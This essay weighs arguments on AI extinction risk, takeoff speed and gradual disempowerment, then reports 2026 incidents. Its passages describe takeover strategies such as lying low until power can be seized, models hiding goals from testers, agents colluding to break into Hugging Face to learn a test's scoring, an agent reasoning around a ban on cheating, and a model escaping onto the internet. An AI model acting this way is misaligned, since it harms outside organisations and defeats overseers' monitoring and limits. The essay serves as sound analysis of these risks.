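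MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the case for extinction risk, similarly argues that you can't test whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Most people would think of the strategy "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power", so a superintelligence certainly would too.

How far a clean record should reassure you depends on whether the tests would have exposed a hostile system. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a system has a hidden hostile goal, and it then passes every test. If a hostile system would have failed at least one test 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 4%, and if it would have failed one half the time, the chance falls to about 18%. If it could always tell a test from a real opportunity, the chance stays at 30%, however many tests it passes.

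As evidence, MIRI cites an Anthropic experiment from January 2024. Researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions, and it kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, though not very competently, about when to lie. The experiment shows that a model can hide an aim from its testers, but not how often such aims arise by accident, because the researchers trained this one in deliberately.

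### What the two sides assume

Alexander thought the choice between the two cases depended mainly on a few questions about how AI would develop. One was how coherent it would become, meaning how consistently it would work towards a single goal. An ant has little more than reflexes, while people sometimes make long-term plans, so greater intelligence may bring greater coherence. Alexander expected humanity to die if AI became single-minded at the equivalent of an IQ of 150, but to manage to survive with the help of less single-minded systems if this happened only at 1,000.

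MIRI expects AI to have coherent goals because long, difficult tasks require persistence. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes tactics when an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. A similarly persistent AI with a wider range of abilities would treat people who tried to switch it off or change its goal as obstacles, even without a survival instinct. But chess has one fixed objective, while customers want an AI that drops a task when they tell it to, so commercial pressure favours obedience as well as persistence.

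Alexander also considered whether AI systems would cooperate with each other against people. He imagined one AI that wants to fill the world with sugar crystals and another that wants protein crystals. They could agree to overthrow humanity and split the Earth, but either could instead offer to help people in exchange for some crystals. He thought a revolt would require a lot of communication, which people could intercept, and he noted that most slave revolts had failed. Yudkowsky worries that superintelligent systems could prove to each other that they would keep a bargain, without discussing it. Alexander expected AI to be good at alignment research before it could produce such proofs.

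His comparison with rivals works less well for copies of one model. Companies can run an enormous number of copies of a trained model, and if its goal is wrong, every copy may have the same wrong goal. The copies would then have less to negotiate about than two strangers would.

People would also need to check any solution the helpers gave them. It took Isaac Newton to invent calculus, but many schoolchildren can use it and see that it works. If alignment is like that, even an untrustworthy AI could provide a solution that people could verify. A pessimistic friend of Alexander's replied that Newton's theory of gravity also seemed correct to everyone who used it, until Einstein found a subtle flaw. Harms sets a similarly high standard by comparing alignment to computer security, where checking 90% of a bank's software doesn't mean the money is probably safe.

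Alexander answered that some kinds of help are easier to check than others. If an AI offered a method for reading other systems' goals, researchers could test it on many models whose goals they already knew. This is a good way to detect a useless method, but it might not detect one that works on every test model and fails on a far more capable system.

The time available also depends on how hard it is to make a decisive weapon. Alexander thought that nuclear weapons or a pandemic wouldn't be decisive while AI still needed people to run the power stations, because killing them would shut the AI down too. It would have to wait until robots ran nearly all industry, or invent nanotechnology, tiny machines that can copy themselves and build whatever it needs. Some scientists think such machines are impossible. Yudkowsky thinks an AI only slightly cleverer than the greatest human geniuses might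 be able to design them. If so, there would be very little time between the first useful AI helpers and the first AI able to destroy the world.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence might think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do about 200 years of human thinking every week. It concedes that experiments wouldn't speed up as much, though it expects a very fast thinker to need fewer of them. If experiments remained slow, a hostile system would have to run many of them without anyone noticing. That would favour the defenders, who could run theirs openly.

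A sudden jump in ability could make all these questions irrelevant, because there would be no slightly weaker systems to help. Alexander gave the example of a training run that took AI from an IQ of 90 to 1,000, with little or no time at 200. He admitted that takeoff speed mattered more than its place near the end of his list suggested, and that some people thought almost everything depended on it.

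### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. *The Problem* is a separate text, but it gives much the same argument in four steps:

1. AI won't stop at human level. Go programs took about a year to go from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one.
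2. A superintelligence will pursue goals, because it couldn't complete long and complicated tasks otherwise.
3. Its goals will be wrong. Engineers don't write an AI's goals into it. They adjust a huge network until it behaves well in training, which many different goals could make it do.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals will want resources that people need to live, and will want to prevent them from building a rival. It will be clever enough to succeed.

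MIRI supports the third step with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people didn't evolve the goal of having as many as possible. They evolved, for instance, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped their ancestors survive and now leads them to eat junk food. Similarly, an AI might learn goals that lead to good behaviour in training but not later.

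Developers have an important advantage over evolution, because they can think about future situations and train an AI for them. Harms agrees that this offers some hope. But he doubts that AI companies are doing it well enough, or that anyone can anticipate the situations that technologies not yet invented will create.

For the fourth step, MIRI considers the reply that a superintelligence might keep people around to trade with. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that this stops working once the stronger partner would gain more by taking the weaker one's resources, just as people didn't go on trading with horses after cars became common.

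MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and they think disaster is avoidable if governments agree to one.

The estimate is so high partly because it assumes there would be no second attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Adler's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has the same title, explains this using spacecraft. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before a landing, and the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars, seems to have crashed because they hadn't anticipated everything it would meet. The book argues that controlling a superintelligence would be harder still. The comparison is a good reason to distrust tests done in advance, but some landers work the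 first time, so it doesn't establish a risk above 90%.

### Whether this case needs a fast takeoff

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in Asterisk, Collier objects that the book depends on a fast takeoff but hardly argues for one. She counts two sentences about it in the introduction. She says the claim that humanity gets only one attempt assumes that today's systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us much. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, she argues, people should have more than one chance. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between village idiot and Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there.

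Yudkowsky responded that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED abbreviates the book's title) agrees that the core argument works even without an intelligence explosion. Collier then conceded that she had gone too far by singling out an intelligence explosion, but maintained that the book's argument still needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

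*What the discontinuity is if not FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for an intelligence explosion) discusses a story Yudkowsky has used to explain his position. In the story, someone raises a dragon in a city and can correct their mistakes while it is small. Once it is strong enough to burn the city down, everything they learned from the small dragon has to work on the large one the first time. It doesn't matter whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow, because at some point it becomes able to kill them.

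Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to use AI safely when you can't trust it, accepted that this change is real but denied that it makes failure likely, because an AI's wish to take over and its ability to do so might appear at very different levels of capability. If the wish came much earlier, researchers could catch weak systems plotting and find out what stops them. If the ability came much earlier, people could ask for help from systems that were more capable than they were and weren't plotting. People would have little chance to learn only if the two arrived close together.

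A gradual takeoff would give researchers more time to study any AI systems that plot to take over before they can succeed. Suppose systems start plotting 10 points before they are capable of succeeding, on an index like Epoch's. At 15 points a year, researchers would have eight months to study them. If AI research sped up eightfold, they would have one month. But even a gradual takeoff can't guarantee that the plotting would start before the ability to succeed.

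Yudkowsky replied that many things would change at once when AI became able to take over. He imagined two dozen changes. Researchers had seen early signs of twelve and correctly guessed six more, but the remaining six would surprise them and cause a third of their safety measures to fail. Shlegeris saw no reason to expect so many simultaneous changes if progress was gradual.

People might survive even if a third of their safety measures failed. Suppose there are three measures, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working. People's chance of survival is about 30% if they need all three to work, but about 96% if any one is enough. Real measures probably wouldn't fail independently, because an AI clever enough to deceive one monitor would be more likely to deceive the others. But developers can choose measures that work in different ways, and a slower takeoff would give them more time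 to do so.

One of MIRI's critics in the same debate guessed that three years with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. That would reduce a 90% risk to about 30%, which is close to Alexander's estimate. The guess isn't based on data, but it shows how much of the disagreement between MIRI and people with moderate estimates could come from how much they think a few such years would lower the risk.

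They also disagree about what to do. People who value those years want to use them for research and controls, but MIRI thinks this would probably fail and wants governments to stop development first. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander describes a similar disagreement about how to persuade people. The more moderate side thinks cautious language keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public might respond to a blunt warning.

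### Multiplying the stages

Another way to get a moderate estimate is to break the path to disaster into stages and multiply their probabilities. With five stages, each 90% likely to go wrong if the earlier ones have, the chance that all of them go wrong is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each is 80% likely, the chance is 33%, so someone can be quite pessimistic about every stage and still think humanity will probably survive.

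The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this method in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Harms, who wrote a long reply, lists his five ways in which disaster might not happen:

| Way out | Chance it works if the others above it fail | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods, and companies use them | 70% | 8.1% |
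| People see a near miss and shut AI down in time | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog found even his 2.6% estimate appalling, and it covered only the risk of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. He put the chance of permanent disaster from people misusing AI at about 8%, so his total was above 10%.

His 2.6% isn't directly comparable with MIRI's figure of over 90%, because he allowed for people never building dangerous AI or shutting it down, while MIRI assumed that governments wouldn't act aggressively. Leaving out his first and fourth stages gives a risk of about 7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8). Most of the disagreement remains, mainly because he is far more optimistic than MIRI about the two alignment stages.

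Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the "multiple stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for several related mistakes. Someone might fail to update their later estimates after imagining that the earlier stages went wrong, overlook other routes to the same result, or give every stage a cautious middling probability, so that multiplying them produces a tiny number. To show how easily small numbers add up, Harms gives an example that errs towards pessimism. If you thought humanity had a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, you would put the chance of extinction over the century at 63%.

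The two alignment stages overlap. Bentham's Bulldog expects ordinary training to work mainly because developers can shape an AI's behaviour by rewarding it, and this is also part of why he expects better methods to succeed. If ordinary training has failed, he should be less confident about other methods that work in much the same way.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training and better methods each have a 95% chance of success. If alignment is hard, each has a 45% chance. Each still has a 70% chance overall, as Bentham's Bulldog assumed. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, so the chance that better methods will succeed falls to 49%. His final estimate then rises from 2.6% to 4.4%.

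The fourth stage may depend on the same thing. AI that has defeated every attempt to align it may also be good at hiding, so people would be less likely to see a near miss. They might also react badly to one. Alexander imagined a car company that denies a fault and refuses to recall its cars, while the cars help to conceal the fault. If the chance of a timely shutdown were 20% instead of 60%, the estimate would rise to 8.8%. Adding the 8% for misuse would bring it to about 17%, well within the moderate range. That is higher than Toby Ord's estimate of around 10%, which Harms suggests as a more sensible position.

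Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the accusation. He said he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed, which is the correct procedure. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* also argues that multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid, and that the real mistakes are treating an optional stage as necessary and failing to imagine what you would have learned by the time you reached each stage.

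The post, a dialogue between a fictional pessimist and a fictional optimist, directs the accusation at the pessimists. If two dozen things have to go right when AI becomes able to take over, and each has a 95% chance, humanity's chance of survival is only 29%. To reach 90%, each would need a chance of about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. But the same argument could once have been used to show that nobody would build a good image generator, because it would have to learn about hands, birds, colour and composition separately. These abilities all came from the same training, and safe behaviour in different situations might too.

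Dividing the future into stages is still useful for finding out where people disagree, but much less useful for producing a final estimate, which depends heavily on which failures tend to occur together and which routes to disaster are included. Harms names several routes that the five stages leave out, including misuse, a single rogue system, and a gradual loss of human control without any AI trying to overthrow people.

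### Losing control slowly

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop that possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI could do all of this better and more cheaply, these systems could carry on without most people and would be under less pressure to serve their interests.

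Nobody would have to choose this outcome. A company that kept human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a government that insisted on slow human decisions might fall behind a rival. Each change could look sensible, and many would bring benefits. The changes could also reinforce each other. Companies run by AI could grow richer and gain more influence over governments, which could then change the law in the companies' favour. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually lose almost all influence over their future, permanently, and might not survive.

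A slow takeoff doesn't prevent this, and in some ways makes it easier, because people would have years to become dependent on AI. A hostile system also wouldn't need a decisive weapon like the nanotechnology in Alexander's argument if people had already put AI in charge of factories, power stations and armies.

Countries that depend mainly on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because a government that can fund itself without taxing its citizens often has less need to listen to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when the government's income depends much less on people's work. Pensioners also keep their votes and property after they stop working, although they live in societies that still depend on other people's labour.

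People could also use AI aligned with their own interests to resist the trend. It could warn them that they were losing influence, explain a complicated law or negotiate on their behalf. This would work better if everyone had access to such systems than if a few companies or officials controlled the best ones. It might still fail if people who followed their AI's advice to slow down kept losing out to those who didn't.

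According to a bleaker argument, most ordinary humans would be dead or unrecognisably changed within about 10 to 80 years even if takeoff were smooth, the first powerful systems were fairly kind, defence were easier than attack, and everyone agreed to leave the Earth to humans. AI systems would still differ in how eagerly they gathered resources, and the most eager would end up with more and build more systems like themselves. Over many generations of systems, this selection could wear away whatever concern for people the early ones had. The argument draws on the economist Robin Hanson's ideas about competition in the distant future.

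That timescale depends on growth rates. Suppose systems whose only goal is growth begin with 1% of all resources and expand by 20% a year, while the rest expand by 10%. They would own half of all resources after about 53 years. If the rates were 100% and 50%, it would take about 16 years. The agreement to protect the Earth would then depend on systems whose goals don't include keeping it.

However, selection might not work that way. A patient system that cared about people could gather resources just as quickly as one that didn't, and spend them on people later. AI systems may also be able to copy their goals into their successors much more exactly than living things pass on their traits, which would leave less variation for selection to act on. Taxes or limits on expansion could remove the advantage, if someone could enforce them.

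Clever AI systems would presumably see the danger too, and might agree on permanent safeguards. The pessimists accept this, but say the agreement would have to come early, while the systems that cared about people still had most of the power. The agreement would also need an authority that could stop any dangerous competitor indefinitely, and nobody knows how to make such an authority trustworthy.

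Some people therefore prefer to deal with problems as they arise. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 couldn't have planned for electricity, aircraft and the internet, and a detailed plan to make industry turn out well forever would probably have done harm. This is a good reason to be wary of grand plans, but people had many generations to adapt to the steam engine, while even a gradual AI takeoff could be over in a few years.

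Many risk estimates leave out these slower outcomes because they cover only extinction or a deliberate takeover. Alexander's 44% estimate for any permanent catastrophe includes them in the 24 percentage points beyond his 20% for extinction. A gradual takeoff could substantially reduce the extinction risk but have much less effect on the other 24 points.

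## What deployed AI shows about adoption, accidents and response

People who expect a gradual takeoff usually believe that AI's effects will spread slowly and that people will respond to visible failures by fixing what went wrong. We can now partly test both beliefs, because businesses have used AI agents for some time and several of those agents have failed in public.

### AI as a normal technology

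Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised numerical risk estimates as unreliable, also make the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their term "normal" also covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They see AI as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They reject fast takeoff and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

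They separate four stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the longer process in which use spreads and organisations change to suit it. Test scores measure progress only in invention. A company can release a better language model in months, for example, but before it changes legal research, somebody has to build a tool on it that cites real cases. Law firms then have to decide to buy the tool, and work out who checks its answers and how to charge for work that used to take an hour and now takes five minutes.

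Electric power took a similar course. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor. They gained much more in the 1920s, after rebuilding their factories around machines that each had a small motor.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect magazine gives two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, self-driving cars and hospital tools that predict sepsis. The cars have taken far longer than expected because they keep encountering unusual situations, and the sepsis tools often fail in real use. When researchers checked one widely used sepsis tool at a Michigan hospital in 2021, it missed about two thirds of cases.

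The argument doesn't require AI models to stop improving, because a very capable new model would still have to pass through the later stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood the argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor applied the idea in 2026 in essays listed in *At a glance*. In February they argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper, and in June they argued that it hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. In August they reported two case studies testing whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and the agents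 used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced.

In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the change to take decades. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that a change on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal however long it takes. *ai is not normal technology* makes a stronger objection. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Unlike a steam engine, which couldn't help its owner redesign the factory, a capable enough AI could rewrite a company's software and train its staff. That would remove some of the delays in adoption, though the AI couldn't make regulators or customers trust it.

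### Counting users and counting use

In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds that a firm uses the technology grow at a steady rate. If AI follows such a curve through these two figures, half of firms would use it by late 2029 and 90% by about 2035. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale much better than a takeoff lasting a year or two.

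Many people who use AI don't use it much. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* (2026) reports a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in which only 37% said that AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk given to historians in November, describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

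AI companies' revenue gives a very different impression. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Both figures come from the prospectus for its public share sale, which the company updated on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) adds that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months.

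The surveys and the revenue figures are compatible because the Census counts firms that use AI at all, while revenue depends on how much they use. Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then. If that measure covers all of Anthropic's sales, those customers account for roughly 70% of its revenue. Some of them may have moved spending from a competitor, but many firms that already used AI must be using far more of it, which a count of users doesn't measure.

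Anthropic's growth has also slowed. Its revenue rose by about 140% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes the slowdown but expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Anthropic's revenue is still far too low to settle whether takeoff will be gradual or fast. The third quarter's $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. If revenue kept growing by 47% every quarter, Anthropic would need just over three years to reach $10 trillion a year, the lowest level at which Paul Christiano would consider a gradual takeoff very likely.

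Revenue also measures only what customers pay, and some of them may be paying for experiments that produce nothing useful. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured results more directly and found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

A 30% rise in releases would make sense if coding had taken up only about 36% of the work on each release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while changing nothing else. The rest of the work would be tasks such as deciding what to build and testing it. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests a further limit, because people don't have more time to try new software just because there is more of it. Some of the extra code may also be of little value. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a large gain at one stage can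 shrink at the next.

### Fast progress behind slow adoption

AI companies can use a new model before the rest of the economy does. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that METR's assessment of Anthropic included test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic's researchers already understand the technology, need no regulator's approval to try it on their own code, and usually lose only some time and computing power if it makes a mistake. A model can therefore go from invention to daily use within one company in a few weeks.

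Inside AI companies, too, not all the extra code turns into progress. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, while METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But a doubling in the pace of AI development matters much more for takeoff than a 30% increase in the number of apps, and it would barely show up in figures on the wider economy.

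Narayanan argues that slow adoption also holds back innovation, since developers learn what a product lacks when customers use it. That is probably true of AI for hospitals or law firms, but it is much less true of AI for AI research, where the developers are the customers. Slow adoption elsewhere could still limit an AI company by leaving it less money for chips, but Anthropic's revenue suggests that this isn't much of a constraint at present.

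Slow adoption is good evidence that current AI won't suddenly transform the economy, but it is little help in predicting how soon AI companies could build something much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI rapidly automates AI research. The figures for 2026 look rather like such a middle ground, with fast progress inside a few companies and slow change almost everywhere else.

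An AI system can also harm an organisation that hasn't adopted it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, had no part in OpenAI's decision to test the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay by someone who works for an AI safety organisation, reports that at least one agent had instructions not to cheat or use the internet and reasoned its way around them.

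Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. It reported a fourth incident in September.

These incidents are examples of misalignment that harmed outsiders, and they fit the prediction that weaker systems will fail visibly before any system can cause a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that every dangerous system will give such a warning. The agents were trying to raise a test score and had little reason to delay misbehaving, but a system seeking power might have a very good reason to do so.

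### What companies and governments did

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

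On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies host independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the speed of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to accept evaluators too.

About a week later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

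President Trump refused to slow AI down and said he would never "stifle" it. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Monitoring of models during training and use, so that they don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
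2. An internal team that checks this monitoring and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The public affairs broadcaster TVW reports that he has also signed orders to limit regulation by the states. His administration relies on developers to volunteer their models for screening by intelligence agencies before release.

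OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after a pause that lasted 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That was only 50 days after the report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

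The accord's signatories met government officials again on 3 December and set their first deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have a board committee meet by then.

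### Which responses were binding and which lasted

| Response in 2026 | Legally binding? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | No | Part of its training stopped for two weeks, and its largest run resumed on 28 August |
| Anthropic's August restrictions | No | Its riskier training stopped for several weeks |
| Independent evaluators inside AI companies | No | Anthropic said it was giving six METR staff regular access |
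| OpenAI's September pause | No | Training resumed after 11 days, without internet access |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Yes | Still open at the end of October |

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The firm describes the investigation as part of growing enforcement pressure after a series of break-ins by AI agents, most notably at Hugging Face. The commission can act against companies that break existing law, but its chairman has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to argue for new rules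 that would keep out competitors.

The pauses were short, with OpenAI's two totaling about 25 days. At a rate of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a complete halt in progress for that long would have set OpenAI back only about one point. The technical repairs and the restrictions on internet access will probably matter more, because they continued after training resumed.

Independent evaluation may also last, but it depends on the companies' permission. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the one for bank examiners, but Mother Jones points out that bank examiners are more strictly independent. One co-author of METR's assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw.

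In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm raises similar questions about the accord's auditors. She says the accord contains a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells this kind of assessment, so it could gain from stricter requirements. Her question is still fair, because an audit is much less useful if a company can choose a lenient auditor or keep the results secret.

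### Did the warning work?

The optimistic reading is that the failures came to light and developers acted on them before anything catastrophic happened. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown ways out of their restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed the faults before restarting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise also uncovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers have released a repaired version, so some people outside AI have benefited too.

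OpenAI also reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised incidents. It let the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research look for weaknesses in its internal systems, and they found several, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. This is roughly how supporters of a gradual takeoff hope people will learn from weaker systems. Shelving a finished model because it exceeded its authority shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned release for safety.

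On the pessimistic reading, people were lucky and the response was too weak. Hugging Face made the July attack public, and OpenAI didn't identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended. A second OpenAI model got onto the internet two months later, despite the August pause. METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported on them. The accord's first deadline falls more than five months after the break-in, long enough for the best AI models to gain about seven points on the Epoch index.

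Competition makes a longer voluntary pause unlikely. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also says the company treats recursive self-improvement as central to its business and expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position can take two weeks to fix a fault, but it will find it much harder to stop for a year over a danger it can't yet demonstrate.

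*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* explains that an earlier personal estimate of a 5–15% risk of catastrophe rested partly on the expectation that politicians would crack down once the danger became real. The essay still considers that possible, and suggests the break-in might prompt it. But the earlier estimate assumed society would react over five to ten years, and the essay now suggests there might be only six months to two years. These judgements depend heavily on gut feeling, as the essay acknowledges, so they are weak evidence about timing. But the essay is right that a sensible response to a warning can still come too late. The first official American rules on gene splicing, for example, came about two years after scientists had asked for a pause. That delay mattered little because the technology turned out to be mostly safe, but a delay of the same length would use up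 half of a four-year takeoff.

The record for 2026 supports the optimists' claim that people will fix particular faults much more than the claim that they will slow development. The July attack didn't kill anyone, so it can't show how governments would react to a deadly disaster. They might pass strict laws very quickly, but relying on that means assuming the disaster would be bad enough to make them act and still leave them able to.

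Containing an AI system is also different from changing what it tries to do. Most of the repairs OpenAI has described make it harder for agents to escape or easier to notice when they try. They don't stop agents from prioritising a high score over following instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authorised scope suggests that OpenAI hadn't solved this problem two months after the break-in. To check whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better, independent evaluators could give it the tests that its predecessor failed.

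## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and revised forecasts

Researchers cannot measure the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so they ask people for their judgement through surveys, forecasting tournaments and long organised debates. The answers differ greatly between groups, and sometimes with the wording of the question.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked them, without naming a date, how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 result for this question as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. The whole survey had 2,778 participants, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

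AI Impacts didn't publish its 2024 survey until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in December 2024, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

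The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points, so opinion may not have changed much. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. Across all three versions of the extinction question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%.

The researchers' expectations about timing changed more. AI Impacts asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people:

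| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

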